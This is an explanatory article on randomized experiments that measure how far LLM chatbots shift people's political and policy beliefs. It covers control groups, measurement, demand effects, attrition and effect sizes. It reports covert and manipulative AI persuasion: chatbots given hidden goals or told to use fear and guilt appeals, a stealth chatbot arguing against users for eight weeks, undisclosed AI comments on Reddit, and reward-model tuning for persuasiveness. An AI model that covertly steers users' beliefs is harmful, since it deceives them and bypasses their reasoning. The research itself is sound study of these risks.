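# Randomized persuasion experiments as evidence of AI influence on beliefs

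## Why does a claim that an AI changed minds need a comparison group?

In a randomized persuasion experiment, researchers randomly assign people either to an encounter meant to change their views or to some other activity, then compare what the two groups believe. Social scientists have used this method to study campaign advertisements and doorstep canvassing. More recently, they have used it to study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on topics ranging from election candidates and conspiracy theories to investments and shopping. These experiments supply much of the evidence on whether AI systems influence what people believe, and that evidence depends on the comparison group as much as on the people who encountered the persuasive AI.

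Suppose a woman starts using a chatbot, mostly for recipes and work emails, though rents occasionally come up. At the start, she rates her agreement with the statement "the government should cap rents" at 40 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Eight weeks later, she rates it at 52. These two ratings alone can't show whether the chatbot caused the change.

A transcript records a chatbot's arguments and how hard it pushed them, but not what the user would have believed without the conversation. How hard a chatbot pushes is also a poor guide to its effect. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had a model argue for or against public policies. They instructed it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and guilt, in one condition but not in the other. These techniques appeared in 30.3%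 of the model's responses with the instructions and 8.8% without them. Yet on these policy topics, the researchers found no significant difference between the two conditions in how far participants' beliefs changed.

A tenant who changes her mind after talking to a chatbot may credit the chatbot or her landlord's last letter, but either way she is guessing at what she would otherwise have thought. Users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView make the same guess publicly when they post an opinion and award a "delta" to any commenter who changes it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, a team at the University of Zurich secretly posted 1,783 AI-written comments there and collected 137 deltas. Some of those posters might have changed their minds anyway, after the next human reply or a night's sleep. The team did compare the AI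 accounts with human commenters, whose success rate was about 3%, and put the AI's rate at three to six times that. But that comparison is only between AI and human commenters in one forum, so it doesn't show what the posters would have thought with no reply.

That leaves the two ratings, 40 and 52. Attributing the 12-point difference to the chatbot requires assuming that her rating would have stayed at 40 without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this kind of assumption temporal stability and gives a light switch as an example of where it usually holds. It is less likely to hold for opinions about rent over eight weeks. The assumption looks better within a single sitting. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, the control group's first and second ratings correlated at 0.94. But that correlation only means that people kept their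 places relative to one another, and it would be just as high if everyone's rating had risen by three points.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write Y(1) for the rating the woman would give after eight weeks with the chatbot, and Y(0) for the rating she would give after the same eight weeks without it. These are her potential outcomes, and the effect of the chatbot on her is Y(1) − Y(0). She used the chatbot, so Y(1) is the 52 she reported. Y(0) is the counterfactual, and it was not observed. If Y(0) is also 52, the chatbot had no effect on her rating, however forceful the transcript. If Y(0) is 60, the chatbot left her rating 8 points lower than it would otherwise have been, even though the rating rose over the eight weeks.

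Nobody can observe Y(0), because she cannot spend the same eight weeks both with and without the chatbot. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Hernán and Robins (2020) describe it as a missing-data problem in their standard textbook, *Causal Inference*. One of the two outcomes is always missing, so in general no analysis can recover the effect on a particular person.

Researchers get round the problem by asking about a group. The average treatment effect is the mean, over everyone in the experiment, of the individual effects:

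ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E stands for the mean. The right-hand side is what makes research possible, since it is a difference between two averages and different people can supply them. It matters a great deal which people, though. Suppose a researcher simply compares those who chose to use a chatbot (A = 1) with those who did not (A = 0). Holland shows that if the chatbot moves everyone by the same amount, the difference in the two groups' observed means equals

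ATE + {E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]}

The term in braces is the gap that would exist between the two groups even if there were no chatbots. If young renters use chatbots more than older homeowners do, and also favor rent caps more, that gap is positive, and the researcher will mistake it for persuasion.

Random assignment removes the gap. When a coin toss determines who talks to the AI, A is unrelated to age, rent, stubbornness or anything else about a person, including both potential outcomes. The average Y(0) in the AI group is then, in expectation, the same as the average Y(0) in the control group (the participants assigned to the comparison condition). The term in braces is therefore zero, and the difference in means estimates the average treatment effect. The groups can still differ by chance in any one draw, but the likely size of that difference shrinks as the groups grow.

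In a hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly assign 2,000 people, half to a chatbot that argues for rent caps and half to a control condition. Average support for rent caps starts at 40 in both groups, then rises to 52 in the AI group and 43 in the control group. The AI group moved by 12 points, but the control group moved by 3 without the AI, perhaps because of the news or because answering a question twice makes people think about it. The estimated effect of the AI is therefore 52 − 43 = 9 points, not 12. This is an average, so some people may have moved a great deal and others not at all.

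The calculation also assumes that one person's assignment does not affect another person's answer. Hernán and Robins call a violation of this assumption "interference". If people in the AI group repeat the chatbot's arguments to friends in the control group, the control average no longer reflects how people would have answered without the AI. Strangers in a half-hour online survey have little chance to do this. The risk is greater when a study lasts eight weeks or includes people from the same household.

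### The steps of a trial

Most experiments with chatbots follow a similar order. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. Each participant first rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the participant to a conversation partner. Because the first rating came before the assignment, the treatment could not have affected it, and the researchers could use it to adjust for chance differences between the groups.

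Next came the conversation, typed, with a minimum of two exchanges and a maximum of ten; the median persuasive conversation ran to six exchanges and 14 minutes. The AI persuaders worked from written instructions to win the participant over by providing information. People in the control group also had a chat, with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Everyone then rated the same proposal again, and the researchers reported the effect as the difference from the control group in percentage points, meaning points on the 0–100 scale. (Whether a changed rating is a changed belief, or partly an attempt to give researchers the answer they seem to want, is a further problem.)

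The last step is the debrief, in which researchers explain the purpose of the study and correct anything misleading they told participants. It matters most when the experiment involved deception. Akbulut and colleagues told some participants that they were testing an investment platform, with funds that the researchers had made up, and at the end everyone had to watch a video, read an explanation and take a quiz. In the shopping experiment of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the researchers revealed which products were sponsored during the debrief, then let participants reconsider whether to keep the book they had picked or take a dollar instead. Researchers who study elections also worry that the experiment itself might shift votes. In the studies described in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), participants knew that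 they were talking to an AI and received a full debrief, and the researchers randomized which side the chatbot took so that the experiment would not move opinion overall.

### What "without the AI" can mean

"Without the AI" can describe more than one condition. Holland argues that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. In an experiment, that other cause is the control condition the researcher picks, so the same chatbot can have a large effect compared with one control and a small effect compared with another.

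In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat about something else did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI's effect was about 13 points compared with the neutral chat, 4.6 compared with the debaters, who had paid time to prepare, and 8.2 compared with randomly recruited laypeople. All three figures are correct, and which one is relevant depends on what would happen without the AI. A charity considering replacing its canvassers needs a comparison with people, while someone worried about voters whom no canvasser would have reached needs a comparison with the neutral chat or with no conversation.

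Researchers can also compare conversation with a static text to measure what conversation adds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Argyle (2025) also found that persuasive AI changed attitudes relative to a control group, but found little evidence that interaction added much to a single generic message. If that message had been the only control, the study might well have reported that conversational AI barely persuades. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared language models with standard campaign advertisements, the alternative a campaign manager would care about, and found that the models outperformed the advertisements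 across 19,145 participants.

Static material may not be neutral either. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group turned over information cards that favoured one side, as the chatbot did. In the health experiment, people who talked with a model that had no instructions to manipulate were less likely to strengthen an existing preference than people who read the cards. Because the cards were slanted too, this shows only that the chatbot strengthened preferences less than the cards did, not that it put people off what it recommended.

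A neutral chat is an active control, a comparison condition in which participants also do something. Because it takes up a similar amount of time and attention, a difference in ratings is harder to attribute to the novelty of talking with a machine. But a chat on the same topic may itself shift opinions, even if the model doesn't argue for a side. *The AI's Poker Face* used an opinion scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Relative to the control group, the chatbot that argued for "not far enough" moved people by 0.96 in its direction, and the one that argued for "too far" moved them by only 0.38 in the other. A non-directive chatbot also moved people, by 0.37 towards "not far enough". Relative to that chatbot, the two persuaders' effects are 0.59 and 0.75, which makes them roughly equal.

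For the woman with the recipes, the most natural alternative is probably an ordinary chatbot, since she would have used one anyway. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment very close to her case. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The first two groups differ only in the hidden instructions, so comparing them isolates the effect of those instructions. The comparison cannot detect any slant the unmodified chatbot already has, because both groups would receive it.

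In some experiments, every group talks to a persuasive AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), everyone talked to the same persuasive chatbot and only the disclosure beforehand varied, so the experiment measured the effect of the disclosure. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), every participant talked with a chatbot that represented a partisan group, and the researchers varied which group it was and whether the chatbot agreed with the participant. *Just the Facts* (2026), on conspiracy beliefs, compared several versions of one persuader and found a credible difference only for the version instructed not to use evidence and reasoned counterargument. Designs like these are good for finding which part of a conversation has an effect, but measuring how much the whole conversation changed people's beliefs still requires a group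 that did not have it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and covert influence

In this research, persuasion often means any communication, fair or unfair, that aims to change a belief or an action. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses the word more narrowly for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. The wide sense is more useful for reading experiments, because either reasons or manipulation can raise a rating from 40 to 52.

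Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, for example through deception or pressure, though where it begins is disputed. Influence is covert when the person doesn't know its aim or doesn't know it is happening. A shopper who asks a chatbot for a book recommendation knows that it is steering her, but may not know that a publisher is paying for the recommendation. A user whose chatbot works a case for rent caps into advice on her household budget may not know that anything is steering her. Covert influence doesn't require false claims or pressure. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, gave one version of their model a hidden goal and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

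A comparison group is most needed when the influence is covert. After an open argument, participants can at least identify the conversation and say which points struck them, though such reports are unreliable. They cannot report influence they did not notice, and people seem to notice little. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people seldom detected manipulative turns in a conversation. Even when the partner argued openly, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

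An interview with someone in Kalla's stealth group would have the same problem. She had no reason to see any of the chatbot's remarks as persuasion, so she could not say which of them had changed her mind, or whether any had. The average rating among people who used the unmodified chatbot is an estimate of what her rating would have been if she had used it too.

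## How do experiments measure a change of belief, and is the change real?

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so these experiments rely on what people report. Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues asked three such questions about each policy and averaged the answers to reduce the effect of any one careless answer. Other researchers offer five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which are quick to answer but can miss small changes. If the options are evenly spaced, they are 25 points apart, so the woman who moved from 40 to 52 on rent caps might choose "neither agree nor disagree" both times.

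When the statement is a factual claim, the rating usually measures how confident someone is that it is true. In the "DebunkBot" study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), a chatbot argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. They rated the theory on a scale from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). Someone who drops from 90 to 70 has become less sure of the theory but still believes it.

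Scales that set two options against each other are harder to interpret. Lin, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). In reviewer reports published with the article in *Nature*, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu asked what a 50 meant, since it could indicate equal support, equal dislike or a lack of interest in both. They also asked whether making participants compare the candidates had inflated the effect. The researchers replied that they had separately asked how people would vote, with a third candidate and not voting among the options, and that these answers had moved by a similar amount.

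Another reviewer objected that a voter who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had switched. The researchers again pointed to the voting question. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with the pro-Trump one. In similar experiments on the Canadian and Polish elections, the shift was about 10 percentage points among people who had not supported the chatbot's candidate at first.

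### One result in several units

In the hypothetical rent-cap trial, the AI group ended at an average of 52 and the control group at 43. Suppose that the final ratings in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (SD, the usual spread of answers) of 30, and that first and second ratings correlate at 0.94, as they did in the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*. The same result then looks like this:

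| Unit | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|
| Points on the 0–100 scale | 9 |
| Steps on an evenly spaced five-point scale | 0.36 |
| Relative change in the average rating | 21% higher |
| SDs of the final ratings | 0.30 |
| SDs of each person's change | 0.87 |
| Share of people above 50 | 53% instead of 41%, or 12 percentage points |

The two SD figures differ because people's positions vary much more than the amount they move during one sitting. With an SD of 30 points for the ratings and a correlation of 0.94 between the before and after ratings, the SD of the changes is 30 × √(2 × (1 − 0.94)), or about 10.4 points. A 9-point shift is therefore 0.3 of the first SD and 0.87 of the second. Psychologists conventionally call 0.3 SD a small-to-medium effect and 0.87 SD a large one, so a reader who sees "0.87 SD" needs to know which SD was used.

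The share of people who end up above 50 depends heavily on where they start. A 9-point shift moves most people past 50 if nearly all of them start between 40 and 49, but it moves nobody past 50 if they start between 10 and 30.

Real results mix these units too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with human persuaders. The AI's advantage averaged 16.5 more people in every hundred. On the rating scale, its advantage in the first study was 4.6 to 8.2 points. Comparing the 48% with another study's 3-point shift would make the AI look sixteen times as persuasive. The 48% also includes opponents who would have crossed the middle after a neutral chat, such as someone who started at 49 and answered a little differently the second time, so it doesn't measure the AI's effect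 alone.

Measuring several outcomes also makes it more likely that at least one result will be "significant" by chance. One of the *Nature* reviewers counted more than 40 statistical models in the election study's supplement and asked for a correction for multiple tests. Lin and colleagues at first thought this unnecessary because they had preregistered only one or two main outcomes per experiment. They later added the correction, labelled their unplanned analyses as such, and reported that their conclusions barely changed. The reviewer had expected the correction to shrink the effects, but Lin and colleagues correctly noted that it only changes how strong the evidence for them must be.

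### Why researchers ask more than once

Random assignment makes a first rating unnecessary for a fair comparison. Researchers usually take one anyway because most of the variation in final ratings comes from where people started. They then fit a model such as

final rating = a + b × first rating + τ × AI + error

where AI is 1 for people assigned to the chatbot and 0 for the control group, and τ (tau) is the estimated average treatment effect. In effect, the model compares people who began at the same place. If the two ratings correlate at 0.94, the first one accounts for 0.94², or 88%, of the variance in the second. With only 12% left unexplained, the estimate is about as precise as one from an experiment with eight times as many people and no first rating. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model of this kind that also adjusted for the policy under discussion and the number of conversations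 a person had already had.

Subtracting one rating from another avoids a problem with asking people directly whether the chatbot changed their minds. People tend to use that question to express what they think of the policy or the chatbot.

Two ratings, one before a conversation and one after, can't show when the person's belief changed. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants for a new 0–100 rating after every message from GPT-5, usually four times in a conversation. GPT-5 supported the statement if the first rating was 50 or below and opposed it otherwise. They scored persuasion as (final − first) × s, where s is 1 when GPT-5 supports the statement and −1 when it opposes it.

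Moore and colleagues sorted 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed over time. The 44 people in one group moved an average of about 4 points in the chatbot's direction. The other 40 moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group well. But the sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, and the researchers acknowledge that these two differ mainly in how far people moved overall. There may therefore be no sharp line between people who can be persuaded and people who can't.

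Choosing the chatbot's side from the first rating also means that an error in that rating can look like persuasion. Someone who carelessly answers 20 when she would normally say 35 will probably answer higher the next time, whatever the chatbot tells her, and because the chatbot argues for a higher rating, her correction counts as persuasion. Removing this error requires a control group. People who discuss something else also correct themselves, so researchers can subtract their average change. All three groups that met a persuader moved significantly further than the control group, but going by the reported group sizes, the control group had only nine people, and the researchers recruited some groups at different times.

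### Do participants say what they think?

A participant who spends fifteen minutes with a partner arguing for rent caps can guess what the researchers hope to find. If she raises her rating to please them, the increase is a demand effect. Comparing her with a control group that chatted about something neutral doesn't remove this effect, because the control group had no hint of what the researchers wanted.

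In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Mummolo and Peterson tested for demand effects by repeating five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and telling a random subset what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the treatment effects. Even paying participants to answer as expected did not consistently produce a demand effect.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) used 11 standard tasks from experimental economics, such as dividing money with a stranger. They told some participants that they expected a higher response and others that they expected a lower one. The two groups' responses differed by an average of 0.13 SD. When the researchers said instead that participants would be doing them a favor by going higher or lower, the gap was about 0.6 SD.

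With an SD of 30, the gap of 0.13 SD is about 4 points and the gap of 0.6 SD is about 18. Both gaps compare people pushed up with people pushed down, so the distortion in either direction should be smaller. Even so, 4 points is more than the 2 or 3 points in the American election study, though it is less worrying next to the AI's 13 points in the British one. Neither set of experiments used a long conversation with a persuader, which may be a stronger hint than a sentence in the instructions.

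The usual remedy is to make the study's purpose harder to guess. Lin and colleagues told participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral, although the chatbot's arguments may soon have suggested otherwise. Comparing two persuaders with the same goal is a better safeguard, since both give participants much the same hint about the purpose. In their Canadian and Polish experiments, a chatbot that could not use facts and evidence persuaded people less than one that could. A wish to please the researchers does not easily explain that difference, because participants could have acted on it with either chatbot.

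Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted their participants again five to ten months later, asked the same questions, and could still detect an effect of the AI. They argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to explain as inattentive answering or as telling researchers what they want to hear. This is persuasive, since a participant would have to remember which side the AI took and still care about pleasing the researchers. But most of the effect had gone by then, so the argument covers only the part that remained. The rest may have been real persuasion that faded, or partly politeness. The researchers also had not preregistered the follow-up.

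A wish to appear consistent can have the opposite effect. A person who has just answered 40 may stay near 40 even if the conversation persuaded her, and the experiment will then understate the effect. Researchers can check for this by asking only a random subset of participants for a first rating. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs with and without repeated ratings in six studies. The two tended to give the same results, but repeated ratings made the estimates considerably more precise. Asking four or five times in ten minutes is more intrusive, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it may change people's answers or encourage them to settle on one.

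Inattention also usually makes effects look smaller. If one person in ten clicks at random in both groups, a true effect of 10 points shows up as about 9. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen out people who were not engaging with the task. Screening is safest before random assignment. A boring or irritating conversation partner could make people look inattentive, and removing those people afterwards would leave groups that no longer match. Message length is another sign of engagement. In the American election study, people's first messages averaged about 32 words, and later ones were only slightly shorter.

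### Who leaves, and who was never there

Attrition is the loss of participants between assignment and measurement. It biases the comparison when different kinds of people leave each group. If an insistent chatbot causes the people who most strongly disagree with its position to quit, those who remain in the AI group will look more persuaded, even if nobody changed their mind.

About 6% of participants in Lin and colleagues' study dropped out between the first questions and the end. Dropout did not depend on which candidate the chatbot supported, and those who stayed in each group had similar starting views, so the comparison between the two chatbots is still fair. But a reviewer worried that people willing to finish the conversation might be more open to a chatbot's arguments. Equal dropout does not rule this out, so the result applies only to people who finish such conversations. The researchers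 couldn't say when the others left because their software did not save partial conversations.

In the four studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, 3.5–5.0% of participants left after meeting their partner. In the first two, more people left the groups with human persuaders than the groups with an AI. The researchers therefore calculated Lee bounds, which show how much the missing people could change the result. If, for example, 97% of the AI group and 94% of the human group finish, about 3% of the finishers in the AI group would have left if they had met a human, but nobody knows which ones. The researcher recalculates the effect without the 3% who gave the highest final ratings, then without the 3% who gave the lowest. The true effect for people who would have finished either way should lie between the two results, provided that everyone who finished with a human would also have finished with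 an AI. Even at the lower bound, the AI was more persuasive than the humans.

No calculation of this kind can include people who never signed up. One *Nature* reviewer argued that someone who joins a survey panel and agrees to talk with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and that distraction and cynicism would weaken the effect in a real campaign. Lin and colleagues agreed that their participants might show larger effects than other people, and wrote that getting opposing voters to talk to such a chatbot would be a major challenge. Their experiments in Canada and Poland show that the effect is not limited to Americans, but those participants had also agreed to take part. People who were more involved in politics were persuaded less.

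Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited paid volunteers online, many of whom took part several times. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was already present in people's first sessions, and it was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. The result is therefore less likely to depend on practised participants or one unusual group. But every subgroup consisted of volunteers, and payment kept them in conversations that someone at home could simply leave. Applying the result to everyone else requires evidence about who would start such a conversation and stay in it.

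### Is a changed rating the same as persuasion?

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most trials reduce persuasion to a short-term change of attitude, treating a message as a stimulus and a rating as the response. Their objection would apply even to sincere ratings from a representative sample, because in communication research persuasion can also mean a lasting revision of belief, a change in behavior or a new habit of looking for information. They also want researchers to study what people think a chatbot is, how they imagine it works, whose interests they think it serves and how well they can judge its claims.

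In one conversation from the DebunkBot study, a participant told the chatbot that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Researchers who examined the conversations call this negative anthropomorphism, the attribution of human faults such as gullibility to a machine, and suggest that it helps people resist persuasion. The transcript includes the participant's reason for resisting, whereas a rating would show only that the participant's belief had not changed. But the stated reason may not be the real one, because people who have already decided to resist may use whatever insult comes to mind.

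The objection about time and behavior is fair for many of the experiments, but researchers can address it while still using random assignment. They can randomly assign people to a chatbot, then measure their beliefs months later or whether they donate money. Wardle and colleagues themselves call trials essential and value them for detecting whether an effect exists. They want researchers to add interviews, close reading of transcripts and longer studies.

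They also argue that researchers running a chatbot trial don't fully control the treatment. In the DebunkBot study, the chatbot wrote 1.4 million words from one paragraph of instructions, and no two participants had the same conversation. This variation doesn't bias the average treatment effect, which is the effect of being assigned to that system, whatever it writes. The same is true in trials of human canvassers. But the variation does limit what researchers can conclude, because the result applies to a particular model with particular instructions and may not hold for AI in general.

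Researchers can partly test this by randomizing the instructions too. In Poland, Lin and colleagues compared their detailed prompt with one that only told the model to persuade. The simpler prompt was 1.8 points less persuasive, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.3 points less to 2.7 points more. The wording may therefore matter little, but this result doesn't rule out a difference of several points.

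Wardle and colleagues are most concerned about people who leave angry. One participant told the chatbot, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires", and they suggest that such an encounter might strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken. A transcript can't show whether this happens, but researchers could test it in a trial by asking people beforehand what they think of chatbots, then comparing distrustful people who talked to the persuasive chatbot with distrustful people who did not. Lin and colleagues similarly measured trust in AI before the conversation. People with more trust moved further towards the candidate the chatbot supported, but those with little trust still moved towards that candidate on average.

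## How far do chatbots told to persuade move people?

In the large trials of 2025 and 2026, a single conversation with a chatbot told to persuade usually moved people's answers to political questions by 2 to 13 points on a 0–100 scale. The smallest shifts were on the American presidential election and the largest on British policy questions. In most comparisons, the chatbots persuaded people more than the alternatives did, which included written messages, campaign videos and skilled human persuaders typing in the same chat window.

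Earlier studies gave little sign that AI was more persuasive than people. In 2023, Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, they found no difference between AI and human communicators in their influence on attitudes. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 4,829 people and found that messages from GPT-3-generation language models could shift views on policies such as a carbon tax. Participants read the messages but could not reply to them.

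### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest set of trials is the *Levers* study of 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults for three experiments in which 19 language models argued with them about 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes, though participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 9.4 points toward the chatbot's position, averaged over the versions of the chatbot. Those who had initially disagreed with that position moved 15.2 points.

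The researchers varied the chatbot's features at random, including the model, its instructions, what it knew about the participant and any extra training in persuasion. They could therefore estimate how much each feature added:

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |
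| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.29 |
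| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The written messages, which take about a minute to read, moved people 6.1 points (GPT-4o) and 6.9 points (GPT-4.5), about two-thirds as far as a whole conversation did.

The figure for computation comes from a line fitted across models that differ in size by a factor of more than 10,000. Companies train their models in different ways, which could hide or exaggerate the effect of size. To isolate that effect, the researchers gave the same conversational training to a set of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Among these, ten times the computation added 1.83 points. Among models whose companies did the final training themselves, size made no reliable difference (0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85). Grok-3, which probably took about twelve times as much computation as GPT-4o, moved people 9.1 points, while the March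 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them 11.8.

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size and differ in their post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The 3.50-point gap between them is larger than the 3.19 points the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI does not publish the details of the post-training, so it is unclear which part of it made the difference.

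The researchers therefore tried post-training of their own. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment added almost nothing to their effect. It worked better to use a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the person reading it. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

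The instructions came in eight versions. The plainest, which was only to be as persuasive as possible, moved people 8.3 points. Instructions to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, the most of the eight. Two techniques well regarded by campaigners did worse than the plainest version: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before making a case.

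Personal information added only 0.43 points, and none of the methods for using it added more than one point. The effect was small whether the model received only the participant's first rating and reasons or also details such as age, gender and party. Every chatbot could still tailor its replies to what the participant typed, so the 0.43 points are only the added effect of information beyond what she revealed in the conversation.

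To estimate how far a determined persuader might get, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on their combination of features. These moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at first. They also contained more false claims. The best models in the study were those of May 2025, so later models could persuade people more.

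### Shifts in three national elections

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on a harder subject, the choice between two candidates in a national election. In their American experiment, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a pro-Harris or pro-Trump chatbot. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. David Rand, one of the researchers, described the American results to Scientific American as "not a huge effect".

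About 1,500 people took part in the Canadian experiment and about 2,100 in the Polish one, and the effects were several times larger. The table is based on how people said they would vote. It shows how many more people in every hundred chose a candidate after talking with that candidate's chatbot than after talking with the rival's:

| Election | Candidate | More votes per hundred people | 95% interval |
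|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that were free to use facts and evidence.

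In each row, the two groups talked with chatbots that argued for opposite sides. The difference between the groups therefore combines the support Carney gained from his chatbot with the support he lost because of Poilievre's. The effect of one chatbot would probably be smaller when compared with a neutral chat. The share of people choosing Carney rose by 5.0 percentage points after a conversation with his chatbot, but there was no neutral group to compare that rise with.

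Americans may have moved less because they had already heard so much about Harris and Trump. *Levers* cites earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. Another experiment by Lin and colleagues, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation. Most voters had probably heard few arguments about the subject, and the roughly 500 participants shifted more than those in any of the three national election experiments. But the experiments also differed in country, date and models, so knowledge of the candidates is only one possible reason.

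In the United States, the chatbots also affected people who already supported the candidate being promoted. Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot than after talking with the pro-Harris one, and the corresponding difference for Harris supporters was 2.1 points. At least half of the participants had started at 100% and could not go higher, so most of the change came from the rest. In Canada, neither chatbot significantly raised turnout intentions among its candidate's supporters overall. In Poland, only the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot did.

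### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues compared their American result with the effects of campaign advertisements in earlier experiments and concluded that the chatbots were more persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such comparisons mix different participants and settings, so they tested advertisements and chatbots in the same experiment.

In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 Americans and assigned each to one of two issues. On immigration, participants saw a 30–60 second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, or talked with a chatbot that argued the same, or watched an unrelated video. The researchers counted how many people supported the policy afterwards. Compared with the unrelated video, the advocate's video added 13.5 supporters in every hundred people and the chatbots added an average of 20.3.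 (These are shares of people, not points on a rating scale.)

The comparison on the second issue, a $15 minimum wage, is weaker. A technical fault replaced the advertisement against the increase with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues moved the affected participants to the control group and took the advertisement's effect from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In that study, the advertisement raised opposition by 9.7 percentage points. After reweighting the earlier participants to resemble the new ones, the researchers estimated the effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The reweighting roughly doubles the chatbots' lead, from 3.9 to 7.7 points, even though the two samples differed only slightly in the characteristics the researchers measured.

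That earlier study, from 2025, compared Claude 3.5 with human persuasion and found no significant difference. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to newer models. This is plausible, but the *Levers* results suggest that a model's general ability does not predict its persuasiveness well. Also, nobody has tested the old and new models against the same advertisement in one experiment.

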